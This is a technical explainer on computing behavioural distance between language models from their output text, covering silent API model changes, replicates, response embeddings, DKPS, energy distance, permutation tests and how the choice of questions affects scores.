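# Behavioural distance between language models: computing it from output text, reading the score and setting a threshold

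## What is compared when models are compared by their text

Behavioural distance is a number that expresses how differently two language models answer the same prompts. In a typical case, a developer builds a customer-service tool on another company's language model. The tool reaches the model through an API, an interface through which programs exchange text. In spring the developer tries the model on typical customer questions, approves the answers and puts the tool into use. By autumn the developer wants to know whether the model behind the API still behaves as it did. The only evidence available is the model's text, which consists of the answers saved in spring and the answers to any new requests.

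An unchanged model name in the developer's code is little evidence that the model is the same. On 24 April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek made a model available through its API under the name deepseek-v4-flash. Its change log later lists a version, 0731, with the same structure and size but new post-training, the late stage of training that shapes how a model responds. In September DeepSeek (2026) retired the model and began routing requests for the old name to V4.1-Flash, which has a different architecture. Unchanged code would have received answers from three different models between April and late September.

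DeepSeek announced these changes, but users cannot count on every provider to do so. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). When the researchers wrote to providers about changes they had suspected earlier, two did not reply and two would not share details. Researchers trying to repeat an experiment face the same difficulty as the developer, as do regulators who assess a model once and assume that the API still serves it.

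### The model as a random map

A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a generative model as a random map from prompts to answers. For each prompt *q*, the model has a probability distribution over possible answers, and each request draws one answer, *f(q)*, from it. Two models behave alike on a prompt when their distributions are the same, whether or not two particular answers match.

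Most of the randomness is deliberate. A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For every token *i* that could come next it computes a score $z_i$, and the sampling software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *T* is the temperature, a setting that the user can often choose. If there are only two candidate tokens and their scores differ by 1, the sampler picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time at *T* = 1 and 88% of the time at *T* = 0.5. At *T* = 0 it should always pick that token.

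The distribution also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's message. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (2024), which represents each model as a point on a map, counts one model with different opening sentences as different models. Its experiment made up to 50 models from LLaMA-3-8B-Chat, each with its own fixed sentence about the statistician R. A. Fisher placed before every question. This convention is sensible for anyone who sees only the answers.

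A comparison of output text covers the whole system that produced the text, as accessed through a particular route. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an example from April 2026. After weeks of internal tests had shown no harm, the company added a length limit to the system prompt of its coding tool. A broader set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after shipping it. The change did not affect the API, so a developer sampling through the API that week would have found no trace of it.

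Many parts of that system can change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists further training, quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision), new system prompts, different graphics processors and requests that go to the wrong server. It also distinguishes three levels of access. White-box access includes the weights, grey-box access includes the probabilities the model gave its tokens, and black-box access includes only the output text. Grey-box access is the exception in practice. In the 2025 monitoring study, 23% of responding endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities. The developer in the opening case has black-box access, and can establish that answers have changed but not which part of the system is responsible.

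### Why one answer from each model is not enough

If the developer asks the model the same question in spring and autumn and gets different answers, that is weak evidence that the model has changed, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All the runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and further splits followed. The most common text appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match word for word less than 8% of the time, even though the model had not changed. The differences came from server load. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the arithmetic rounds.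 Occasionally a rounding difference changes which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

An identical answer is also weak evidence that two models are the same. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues show mathematically that at very low temperature, when one token is clearly ahead, a small change to the weights doesn't change the answer's first token. Their method searches for the unusual prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied. A fault may also affect only some requests. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing error in August 2025 sent about 0.8% of requests for one of the company's models to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Even then, a single request had an 84% chance of being routed correctly. At 0.8%, a tester would need roughly 370 independent requests for a 95% chance of encountering the fault at least once.

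The remedy is to collect replicates, which are repeated answers by one model to one question under the same settings. *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) uses $f_i(q_j)_k$ for the *k*-th answer of model *i* to question *j*, and assumes that each model answers each question *r* times independently. Real services can violate this assumption. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so after one request went to a wrong server, its follow-ups tended to go there too. Fifty requests in one session may therefore provide much less information than fifty independent requests.

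### From text to vectors

Replicates leave the developer with two sets of text and no obvious way to measure the difference between them. Counting identical answers does not work for long replies, which hardly ever repeat. Many methods therefore use a separate text encoder to turn each answer into a list of numbers, a vector called the response embedding. The encoder should give "The shop opens at nine" and "Doors open at 9 a.m." nearby vectors, although they share almost no words, and should place "Sale items cannot be returned" well away from both.

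Acharyya and colleagues write *g* for the encoder, so *g(f(q))*, the embedding of model *f*'s response to prompt *q*, is a random vector whose distribution depends on the model and the prompt. They represent each model as a table with one row per question, where each row is the average embedding of the model's repeated responses to that question. A formula then gives the distance between two models from their tables.

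The encoder determines which texts count as similar. "The shop opens at nine" and "The shop opens at ten" may well get nearby vectors, even though the difference matters to a customer.

### When different models are at distance zero

A metric, which is a distance in the strict mathematical sense, is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is zero exactly when the two things are identical. It also obeys the triangle inequality, so going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going directly. A pseudometric has the same properties, except that the distance between different things can also be zero.

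Several common distances between language models are pseudometrics, which means they can be zero for two different models. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions computed from similarities within and between samples. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token, and they note that the resulting distance cannot separate all distributions. For example, suppose one model answers "cats purr" or "dogs bark", each half the time, and a second answers "cats bark" or "dogs purr", each half the time. Each word appears in its position equally often in both models, so the distance is zero, even though the first model's answers are all true and the second's are all false.

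Averaged embeddings have a similar weakness, because two models' answers can have the same average embedding but vary around it quite differently. Even a true metric on the answers is only a pseudometric on the models, because two models can be at distance zero and still differ on prompts that nobody gave them.

A pseudometric can still be the better tool. Gao and colleagues also tried checking whether two answers are identical, a similarity that in principle separates all distributions. But a few long samples may contain no duplicates. At about ten answers per prompt, the cruder position-by-position measure detected more of the changes they had made.

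### Telling a difference from chance

Sampling can also make an unchanged model look as if it has changed. Two batches of answers from the same model will almost never give a distance of exactly zero, so the developer needs to know how large a distance chance alone can produce. The usual starting point is a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no difference. Gao and colleagues write it as *P* = *Q*, where *P* might be the API's distribution of answers at an earlier date and *Q* the distribution now.

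A permutation test checks the null hypothesis using only the answers already collected. For example, the developer might have twenty answers to one question from spring and twenty from autumn.

1. Compute the distance between the spring batch and the autumn batch.
2. Put all forty answers together, shuffle them and deal them into two new batches of twenty.
3. Compute the distance between the new batches.
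4. Repeat the shuffling many times, and count how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one.

If the model has not changed, the labels "spring" and "autumn" are arbitrary, and the real distance should look like any of the shuffled ones. With several questions, the shuffling stays within each question so both batches keep the same mix of questions. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose distance matches or exceeds the real one. If 12 out of 1,000 shuffles do, the p-value is 0.012, which means that if there were no difference, chance would produce a distance at least this large about 1.2% of the time. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the model is unchanged.

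The developer reports a difference when the p-value falls below a level fixed beforehand, often 0.05. That level sets the false positive rate, which is how often the test finds a difference when there is none. At 0.05, the test wrongly flags about one unchanged model in twenty. Power is how often the test finds a difference of a given size when one exists. In simulations with models from 2024, Gao and colleagues compared original models with versions that had been quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in the wording of their output). With a false positive rate of 0.05 and an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, their best test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically missed a real change in nearly a quarter of trials. A test that finds no difference therefore doesn't show that two models are the same.

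### Three questions for one score

Whether two models differ at all, how large the difference is, and whether it matters are separate questions. People often expect to answer all three with a single distance score, but good evidence on one can be poor evidence on the others.

A statistical test checks whether there is any difference, and sensitive tests detect very small ones. Given one model altered by a single step of further training and one unaltered model, the method of Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues ranked the altered one as more changed 87% of the time. They also ran it on 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found 8 changes. One of these matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one about twice the size. A detector this sensitive raises an alarm both for a single training step and for a replaced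 model, and neither the alarm nor a very small p-value shows which occurred. For a difference of fixed size, the p-value tends to shrink as more answers are collected, so a large enough sample will make a trivial difference significant.

To judge how large the difference between two models is, one needs an estimate of the distance between them and another distance to compare it with. Gao and colleagues measured how far commercial versions of Llama models were from the official weights, and how far other language models were from those weights. Some of the commercial versions were further away than an entirely different model would have been. This is much more informative than knowing only that they differed, though the result holds only for the prompts tested and for the services as they were in summer 2024.

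Whether a difference matters depends on what the model is for. In September 2026, DeepSeek announced that requests for V4-Pro would soon go to the new V4.1-Flash too, citing tests in which the new model did better despite being smaller. After users objected, DeepSeek kept V4-Pro available. Better benchmark results do not establish whether the customer-service developer's replacement model still describes the refund policy correctly or keeps to the format that the rest of the tool expects. A small distance can also hide a problem, because an average over fifty questions dilutes a change in one of them, and that may be the question where a wrong answer costs the company money. The developer has to use knowledge of the tool and its customers to decide how much change is acceptable, because the answers alone do not contain that information.

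## Computing a distance from embedded responses

Several formulas reduce the developer's two sets of response embeddings to a single score, and they give different scores for the same responses. The data kernel perspective space (DKPS) is a good starting point because its steps are simple and statisticians have proved results about its accuracy. It places models as points in a space, according to the distances between their averaged response embeddings. Acharyya and colleagues describe the procedure for *n* models as follows.

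1. Put the same *m* questions to every model, and ask each question *r* times.
2. Turn each answer into a vector of *p* numbers with the encoder. The encoder in their own test produced 768 numbers per answer.
3. For each model and each question, average the *r* vectors.
4. Stack a model's averages in a matrix $\bar X_i$, with one row per question.
5. For each pair of models, subtract one matrix from the other and take the Frobenius norm of the difference. That means squaring every entry, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Then divide by $\sqrt m$.
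6. Apply classical multidimensional scaling, which converts the distances between all pairs into coordinates for each model.

Step 5 in symbols is

$$D_{ii'} = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,\lVert \bar X_i - \bar X_{i'} \rVert_F$$

Averaging in step 3 reduces the effect of chance. If γ is the variance of a model's answers to a question, summed over all *p* coordinates, then the average of *r* independent answers has an expected squared error of γ/*r*. Quadrupling the number of replicates therefore halves the typical error.

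The Frobenius norm of the difference is the straight-line distance between the two matrices, with each matrix treated as one long list of *m* × *p* numbers. Its square is the sum of the squared distances for the individual questions. The subtraction makes sense only if each row belongs to the same question in both matrices, so the developer has to reuse the spring questions in autumn.

People who work with other people's saved answers often cannot have every model answer the same questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% of model pairs in one public store of evaluation results had no benchmark in common. The paper extends DKPS to compare answers to similar questions as well as identical ones, and weights each comparison by how similar the two questions are.

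### One pair of models, three scores

Suppose that the encoder produces only two numbers per answer, and that models A and B have each answered two questions several times. Their average embeddings are:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Model B | (0.6, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| A minus B | (0.3, −0.4) | (0, 0) |

The Frobenius norm of the difference is

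$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + (-0.4)^2 + 0^2 + 0^2} = \sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$$

Published versions of DKPS treat this 0.5 differently. Bridgeford and Helm (2026), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, leave it unchanged. Acharyya and colleagues divide it by $\sqrt 2$, which gives 0.354. Three papers divide it by *m*, which gives 0.25: *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space*, *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, and *Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (Browder, Duh and colleagues, 2026).

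Within one study the choice hardly matters. Every pair of models has the same *m*, so all three versions rank the pairs identically. It matters a great deal when someone compares scores from question sets of different sizes. Suppose two models differ by exactly 0.5 on every question:

| Number of questions | Norm | Norm divided by √m | Norm divided by m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
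| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

Only division by $\sqrt m$ gives a score that does not tend to grow or shrink with the number of questions, *m*. The result is the root mean square of the per-question distances, or the square root of the average squared distance. Readers who know *m* and the version used can convert one score into another, but they cannot do so if a paper reports a "DKPS distance" without both.

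The root mean square differs from the plain average of the per-question distances. In the running example those distances are 0.5 and 0, so the plain average is 0.25. The norm divided by *m* is also 0.25, but only because just one question shows a difference. If both distances were 0.5, the plain average would be 0.5 and the norm divided by *m* would be 0.354.

Squaring also gives more weight to differences concentrated in a few questions. If the distance is 1 on one of fifty questions and 0 on the rest, the plain average is 0.02 and the root mean square is 0.141. If the distance is 0.02 on every question, both are 0.02. The root mean square is therefore better than the plain average for detecting one badly changed answer among many good ones, though the per-question distances are better still.

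### From distances to a map

Step 6 turns the distances between *n* models into positions. Classical multidimensional scaling first squares every distance and then subtracts row and column averages:

$$B = -\tfrac12\, J D^{2} J, \qquad J = I - \tfrac1n \mathbf 1 \mathbf 1^{\top}$$

Here $D^2$ holds the squared distances, *I* is the identity matrix and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The matrix *B* describes where the models lie relative to the centre of the collection. Its eigenvectors give the directions along which the models spread, and each eigenvalue measures the spread along its direction. A model's coordinate along a direction is its entry in that eigenvector times the square root of its eigenvalue. The analyst keeps the *d* directions with the largest eigenvalues, often two for a plot.

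If A and B are the only models and the distance is the undivided 0.5, the matrix *B* has one nonzero eigenvalue, 0.125, and the coordinates are −0.25 for A and 0.25 for B. Suppose a third model has an average embedding of (0.3, 0.9) on question 1 and the same average embedding as the others on question 2. It lies on the same straight line, 0.5 from B and 1.0 from A. Adding it changes the coordinates to −0.5 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for the third model. B's coordinate changes even though its answers haven't, because the centre of the collection has moved.

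In this small case the distance between A and B stays at 0.5, but plotting many models in two dimensions may distort the distances. The method keeps the directions in which the whole collection varies most, so if A and B differ in a direction where forty-eight other models hardly vary, their points may almost coincide on the plot. The orientation is also arbitrary, since a rotated or mirrored plot fits the distances equally well. One should therefore quote distances from the matrix *D* and use the plot only as a picture, which is unnecessary for two models.

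Bridgeford and Helm needed coordinates because they wanted to follow 99 simulated US politicians over 14 dates. They put all the politicians at all the dates into one distance matrix and applied multidimensional scaling to it once, so that every position referred to the same axes. To judge whether a politician had moved, they shuffled that politician's answers between two dates and computed the new positions on the original axes, because a change in the axes would have looked like movement.

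### Average answers and single answers

DKPS compares average answers. A natural alternative is to take one answer from each model to every question, measure the distance between the two, and average over the questions. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, used this mean per-prompt distance to compare 32 models on *N* = 10,000 prompts:

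$$D^{\text{mean}}_{m,m'} = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert E_m[i] - E_{m'}[i] \rVert_2$$

In this formula *m* and *m′* stand for models, and $E_m[i]$ is the embedding of model *m*'s single answer to prompt *i*.

When sampling is random, comparing two models' average answers measures something different from comparing their single answers. Suppose one model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, while a second model always answers "it depends". For simplicity, suppose the encoder outputs a single number, with 1 for "yes", 0 for "no" and 0.5 for "it depends". Both models average 0.5, so the distance between their average answers is zero, but the distance between single answers is always 0.5.

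The second figure, though it looks more sensible, is also what the yes-or-no model scores on average against another run of itself. Half the time the two runs give the same answer, at distance 0, and half the time they give opposite answers, at distance 1, so the average is again 0.5. By this measure, the model is as far from itself as it is from a model that behaves quite differently.

The average distance between single answers therefore mixes the difference between two models with the randomness within each. If *Z* and *Z′* are random answers from the two models to one question, with averages μ and μ′, then

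$$\lVert \mu - \mu' \rVert \;\le\; \mathbb E\lVert Z - Z' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \mu - \mu' \rVert + \mathbb E\lVert Z - \mu \rVert + \mathbb E\lVert Z' - \mu' \rVert$$

The last two terms measure how far each model's answers typically are from that model's own average. If each model always repeats its own answer to a prompt, these terms are zero and the two approaches agree. Qiao and colleagues collected one answer per model and prompt, and acknowledge that their distances include this variability. Their formula gives exactly zero for a model compared with itself only because it compares the saved answers with themselves, and comparing them with answers from a fresh run would give a distance above zero.

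Chance also inflates the distance between average answers, but that excess shrinks with more replicates, and one can estimate and subtract it. Collecting more answers does not remove the excess from the single-answer distance.

### Energy distance

Averaging hides differences in spread, while single answers count spread as if it were difference. Energy distance avoids both problems by subtracting the spread within each model from the distance between them:

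$$\mathcal E(P,Q) = 2\,\mathbb E\lVert X - Y \rVert - \mathbb E\lVert X - X' \rVert - \mathbb E\lVert Y - Y' \rVert$$

Here *X* and *X′* are two independent answers from the first model to one question, and *Y* and *Y′* are two from the second. The formula gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for the yes-or-no model and the "it depends" model, and 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for two runs of the yes-or-no model.

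| | Between average answers | Between single answers | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no model and "it depends" model | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Yes-or-no model and a second run of itself | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Baringhaus and Franz proved in 2004 that, in general, energy distance is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, as *On High-Dimensional Change-Point Detection Based on Pairwise Distances* (2025) recounts. The proof requires the average length of the vectors to be finite, which is true of text embeddings.

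Energy distance adds to DKPS by also detecting differences in the spread and shape of the answers. *Single Change-Point Detection via Energy Distance with Application to Genomic Data* (2026) gives a general version that raises each distance to a power between 0 and 2, and any power below 2 detects these differences. If the power were exactly 2, the terms for spread would cancel and leave $2\lVert \mu - \mu' \rVert^2$, which depends only on the averages. *Laplacian U-Processes for Multiple Change-Point Detection in Dependent Text Networks* (2026) cites a 2013 proof that energy distance and MMD are equivalent when the distance used in one corresponds to the similarity measure used in the other.

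Energy distance can be estimated from real answers by replacing each expectation with an average over pairs. Twenty answers from each model to a question give 400 pairs across the models and 190 pairs within each. One answer per model is not enough, because it gives no pairs within a model. The usual unbiased estimate can fall slightly below zero when the models are the same, so a small negative score is not a sign of a programming error. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports such scores in its own comparisons and explains that, by chance, the spread within the samples was slightly larger than the distance between them.

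Leshin and colleagues use energy distance to monitor commercial endpoints. Their system sends 800 short requests, computes the energy distance for each prompt and adds the results. In trials on a model they hosted themselves, it detected a change of model family, version, serving software or numerical precision at the next hourly check. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Energy distance is sensitive in principle to any change in the distribution, but detecting a slight change in spread takes a lot of data.

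If two models each give one fixed answer, at embeddings *x* and *y*, their energy distance is $2\lVert x - y \rVert$, twice the ordinary distance. Suppose every answer from A and B in the running example had exactly its model's average embedding for that question. Question 1 would then contribute 1.0 and question 2 would contribute 0, so the sum that Leshin and colleagues use would be 1.0. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, instead take the root mean square across questions. With the square root of energy distance as the distance on each question, their formula would give 0.707. This version has the advantage that classical multidimensional scaling can reproduce its distances exactly, given enough dimensions.

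So A and B can be 0.25, 0.354, 0.5, 0.707 or 1.0 apart, depending on the formula. *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* suggests that a distance on whole distributions may be necessary when the averages do not capture the property of interest. The paper adds that such a distance is unlikely to work better in every case, because it takes more computation and may need a different question set. For the developer with twenty answers per question, the computation is trivial, so it makes sense to calculate both distances. If the energy distance is large but the distance between averages is small, the change is probably in how much the answers vary.

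### What the encoder does to the scale

Many encoders rescale every vector to length 1. The distance between two such vectors depends only on the angle θ between them:

$$\lVert u - v \rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$$

The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1.41 when they are at right angles and 2, the maximum, when they point in opposite directions. It is 0.447 even when the cosine is 0.9, which seems like near agreement.

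Averages of unit-length vectors have length 1 or less, so two of them can be at most 2 apart. With *m* questions, the maximum DKPS score is therefore $2\sqrt m$ for the undivided norm, 2 for the version divided by $\sqrt m$, and $2/\sqrt m$ for the version divided by *m*. For the last version, the maximum is 0.2 with 100 questions and 0.02 with 10,000, so a score of 0.03 would be 15% of the maximum in the first case and impossible in the second.

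Distances have no such limit when the vectors are not rescaled to unit length. Qiao and colleagues used the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B without rescaling its output. The closest pair among their 32 models, gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4.1-mini, had a mean per-prompt distance of about 6.8, and the old model gpt-2 was on average about 88.5 from the others. Both distances are larger than unit-length vectors allow. Multiplying all the encoder's vectors by ten would also multiply these distances by ten, without making the models any more different.

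Changing the encoder affects the ranking of model pairs less than their scores. Qiao and colleagues encoded all 320,000 answers again with three other encoders, one of them 73 times smaller than the original. Each time, the ranking of the 496 model pairs had a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with the original ranking (1 would be perfect agreement), and the same two models were outliers. This is good evidence that the broad arrangement of very different models does not depend on one encoder, but weaker evidence about two versions of the same model, where the differences are much smaller.

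### Which differences an encoder may miss

The encoder that Qiao and colleagues used processes at most 1,024 tokens, so two answers that differ only after that point get the same vector. The median answer in their data was only 74 tokens long, so this limit can have affected few of the comparisons, but it would matter for a tool that writes long reports.

Other differences reach the encoder but barely change the vector. Qiao and colleagues' encoder computes a vector for each token and then averages them, so one changed figure in a 300-word answer may have little effect on the result. The customer-service developer could therefore get a small distance even when the refund period changes from 30 days to 14, or when a missing bracket leaves the answer's meaning intact but stops the next program from reading it.

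Helm, Ohata and Priebe point out that modern encoders seldom give two different texts exactly the same vector, so in that narrow sense they lose little information. But a very small distance between vectors is of no use if the ordinary variation between replicates is many times larger. A better distance formula can't recover a difference that the encoder has nearly erased. Energy distance registers any difference between two distributions of vectors, but if the encoder gives the old and the new refund period almost the same vector, the two distributions will be almost the same too.

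The developer can check for this before comparing any models by changing the refund period in an approved answer and measuring how far the vector moves, then rewording the original answer without changing its meaning and measuring the movement again. If the rewording moves the vector further than the wrong refund period does, the encoder is unsuitable for detecting that error, and the developer needs a separate check on the refund period.

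### What more questions and more replicates guarantee

*Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* proves that, as the number of replicates grows, the measured distances approach the distances between the models' true average embeddings, and the map approaches the one those true distances would produce. The paper uses a different kind of multidimensional scaling, which chooses the points so that their distances match the given distances as closely as possible.

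With a fixed set of models and questions, it is enough that *r* grows. If the number of questions grows as well, the theorem has two conditions. The first concerns the variance $\gamma_{ij}$ of model *i*'s answers to question *j*. Its average over the questions, divided by *r*, must go to zero:

$$\frac{1}{r}\cdot\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\gamma_{ij} \to 0$$

If the variances have a common upper limit, as they do with unit-length vectors, this condition holds as long as *r* grows, however fast the question set grows. The second condition is that the true distances converge to fixed values as questions are added. If the number of models grows too, those values must also be distances between points on a smooth surface of finite extent.

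The second condition causes a problem because this version of DKPS divides by *m*. With unit-length vectors, the distance cannot exceed $2/\sqrt m$, so it shrinks to zero for every pair of models as questions are added. The theorem still holds, but its true map places all the models at a single point. Dividing by $\sqrt m$ instead fixes this. The condition on the variances is then exactly what the proof requires, because the expected squared error of a model's matrix, divided by *m*, equals the expression above. The distances also converge to useful values if, for instance, the questions are a random sample from a fixed population.

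In the experiments that accompany the theorem, which used up to 174 questions and 50 replicates, the error fell as either number grew. For the same total number of requests, adding questions appeared to help more than adding replicates. *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* therefore used a single replicate in all its experiments, although its theorems require *r* to grow. One replicate is enough when a model always gives the same answer to a question, but it becomes less safe as the answers vary more.

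Consistency concerns the limit and gives no error for twenty replicates. Acharyya and colleagues supply a concentration bound, which limits the error for finite numbers with high probability. They prove that the measured matrix $\hat B$ from the scaling step differs from the true *B* by at most

$$\frac{2L\omega C\sqrt{\Gamma}\; n}{\sqrt{mr}} + \frac{\Gamma}{r}$$

In this expression, Γ is an upper limit on the variance of any model's answers to any question, *L* is an upper limit on the length of a model's matrix written out as one vector, ω describes how light the distribution's tails are, and *C* is a constant. The error in the models' positions has a bound of the same form, multiplied by a factor that depends on the eigenvalues of *B*.

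The first term falls as the number of questions or replicates increases. The second falls only with more replicates, so adding questions cannot bring the bound below Γ/*r*. This limit reflects a real effect, because random errors in the averages make the squared distance too large on every question, and averaging over more questions does not cancel errors that all have the same sign.

For the bound to hold, the averaged answers, after standardising, must have light tails and uncorrelated coordinates. The true map must have a fixed number of dimensions, and the bound on $\hat B$ must be less than half the smallest eigenvalue that the map uses. The same limit *L* must also hold however many questions are asked. Unit-length answers do not satisfy this condition, because a list of *m* such vectors has a length of up to $\sqrt m$. If *L* grows in proportion to $\sqrt m$, it cancels the $\sqrt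 m$ in the denominator, so more questions no longer improve the first term. The experiments suggest that more questions help, but this bound does not prove it for unit-length encoders.

Helm, Ghosh and colleagues prove a different bound for their extension of DKPS. The bound falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, up to a logarithmic factor, and does not require repeated answers, as long as the method gives some weight to questions that are similar but not identical.

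Acharyya and colleagues tested their result on variants of Google's Gemma-2-2b-it, using two questions and a number of replicates that grew as $n^{2.75}$, where *n* is the number of models. With 8 models, or about 300 answers per question, the error was 0.0133 against a bound of 0.1054. With 35 models, the error was 0.0064 against a bound of 0.0101. The bound held every time, but the test was undemanding. The collection contained only four distinct models, however large *n* was, and the "true" positions came from the same pool of 5,623 answers per question from which the researchers drew their samples.

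A developer with two models would find the bound hard to use. The theorem proves that *C* exists but doesn't give its value, and the researchers set it to 0.0005 in their simulations. The guarantee for the map holds with probability at least $1 - 13e^{-nc}$, where *c* is another unspecified constant. With *n* = 2, this lower bound is positive only if *c* is greater than about 1.28.

The eigenvalue condition still gives a rough idea of how many replicates are needed. For A and B at a distance of 0.354, the only nonzero eigenvalue is 0.0625, so the bound must be below 0.031. If Γ were 0.4, the second term alone would require at least 13 replicates per question. Two models half as far apart would require at least 52, because the eigenvalue is proportional to the square of the distance.

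## Choosing the questions

More replicates bring a measured distance closer to its true value, but the true value depends on which questions the tester asks. Models A and B in the running example differ by 0.5 on question 1 and agree on question 2, which puts them 0.354 apart after division by $\sqrt m$. Suppose the tester adds ten questions on which the two models have the same average embedding. The sum of the squared distances stays at 0.25, but *m* rises from 2 to 12:

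$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{12}} = 0.144$$

Dilution has cut the distance by more than half, though neither model has changed. If two models differ by δ on a share *s* of the questions and agree on the rest, the root mean square distance is $\delta\sqrt s$ and the plain average is $\delta s$. Someone could therefore make two models look alike by adding questions that every model answers in the same way, or make A and B look different by asking only question 1 and reporting 0.5.

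Leaving the norm undivided keeps the score at 0.5 however many such questions the tester adds. It doesn't make the difference easier to detect, because each added question brings some chance variation when the answers are real. Bridgeford and Helm simulated a related case with 20 questions, varying how many of them a change affected. When the change affected all 20, their test detected it in 93% of trials. When a change of the same size affected only one question, the test detected it in 8% of trials, about as often as it raised a false alarm. When they made the change on that question 4.47 times as large, so that the sum of the squared changes was the same as with all 20, the detection rate rose to 92%. A short list of well-chosen questions can therefore work as well as a long one if the total change on it is large enough.

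### What the questions contribute and what the models contribute

In *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, Helm and colleagues separate the part of a distance that comes from the questions from the part that comes from the models. They write the squared distance between models *f* and *f′* on question *q* as a sum:

$$d^2\big(P_f(q),P_{f'}(q)\big)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{r}\alpha_\ell(q)\,\phi_\ell(f,f')$$

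Each ℓ stands for a direction, meaning one way the models can differ, such as whether they have seen a company's private accounts. The weight $\alpha_\ell(q)$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly question *q* brings out that difference and is the same for every pair of models. The sensitivity $\phi_\ell(f,f')$, which is never negative, measures how much the two models differ in that way and is the same for every question.

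One direction is enough for A and B. With squared distances between average embeddings, question 1 has a weight of 1, question 2 has a weight of 0, and the pair's sensitivity is 0.25. Averaging the formula over a question set gives

$$d_Q^2=\sum_{\ell=1}^{r}\bar\alpha_\ell\,\phi_\ell(f,f')$$

where $\bar\alpha_\ell$ is the average weight of the questions in the set. With two questions the average weight is 1/2, and with twelve it is 1/12, which is where the fall from 0.354 to 0.144 comes from. The tester controls the average weights, so a score measures the models and the tester's choice together.

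Such a factorization always exists for a finite list of questions, because each question can have its own direction. It is useful only when a few directions are enough. Helm and colleagues expect this to be common because further training, a new system prompt or a new set of documents changes a model in a few particular ways.

A question is orthogonal if its weight is zero in every direction, so it can't help tell the models apart. Questions that reveal a difference are signal questions. Which kind a question is depends on the task. A question about refunds may be a signal question when a developer compares two versions of a customer-service model, but orthogonal when the task is to find which of two models was trained on more chemistry text.

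### How likely a question set is to miss the difference

The factorization leads to a bound on the risk of choosing useless questions. Suppose a tester has *n* models with known labels, for example "trained on sensitive data" and "not trained on it", and wants to label a new model from its position on a map. The tester draws *m* questions at random from some large pool. Let $\rho_\ell$ be the probability that a question from the pool has zero weight in direction ℓ. Then the probability that even the best classifier on the map does no better than guessing is at most

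$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{r}\rho_\ell^{\,m}+\gamma(n)$$

A question set misses direction ℓ only if all *m* questions have zero weight there, which happens with probability $\rho_\ell^m$. Adding these probabilities over all directions gives an upper limit on the chance of missing at least one.

If one question in ten carries signal in the only direction that matters, ρ is 0.9, and ten random questions have a 35% chance of missing that direction. The chance falls to 12% with twenty questions and 1% with forty-four. If there is a second direction that matters, and three questions in ten carry signal in it, the sum for twenty questions is 0.1216 + 0.0008, so nearly all of the risk comes from the direction in which fewer questions carry signal. To bring the chance of missing a single direction below 2.5%, a tester needs 11 random questions if 30% of the pool carries signal in that direction, 36 if 10%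 does and 368 if 1% does.

Labelling more models reduces the term γ(*n*), but asking more questions does not. In one simulation with ten directions and 100 labelled models, about half the time the classifier did no better than guessing, however many questions it had. Ten yes-or-no properties can combine in 1,024 ways, and 100 models cover few of them.

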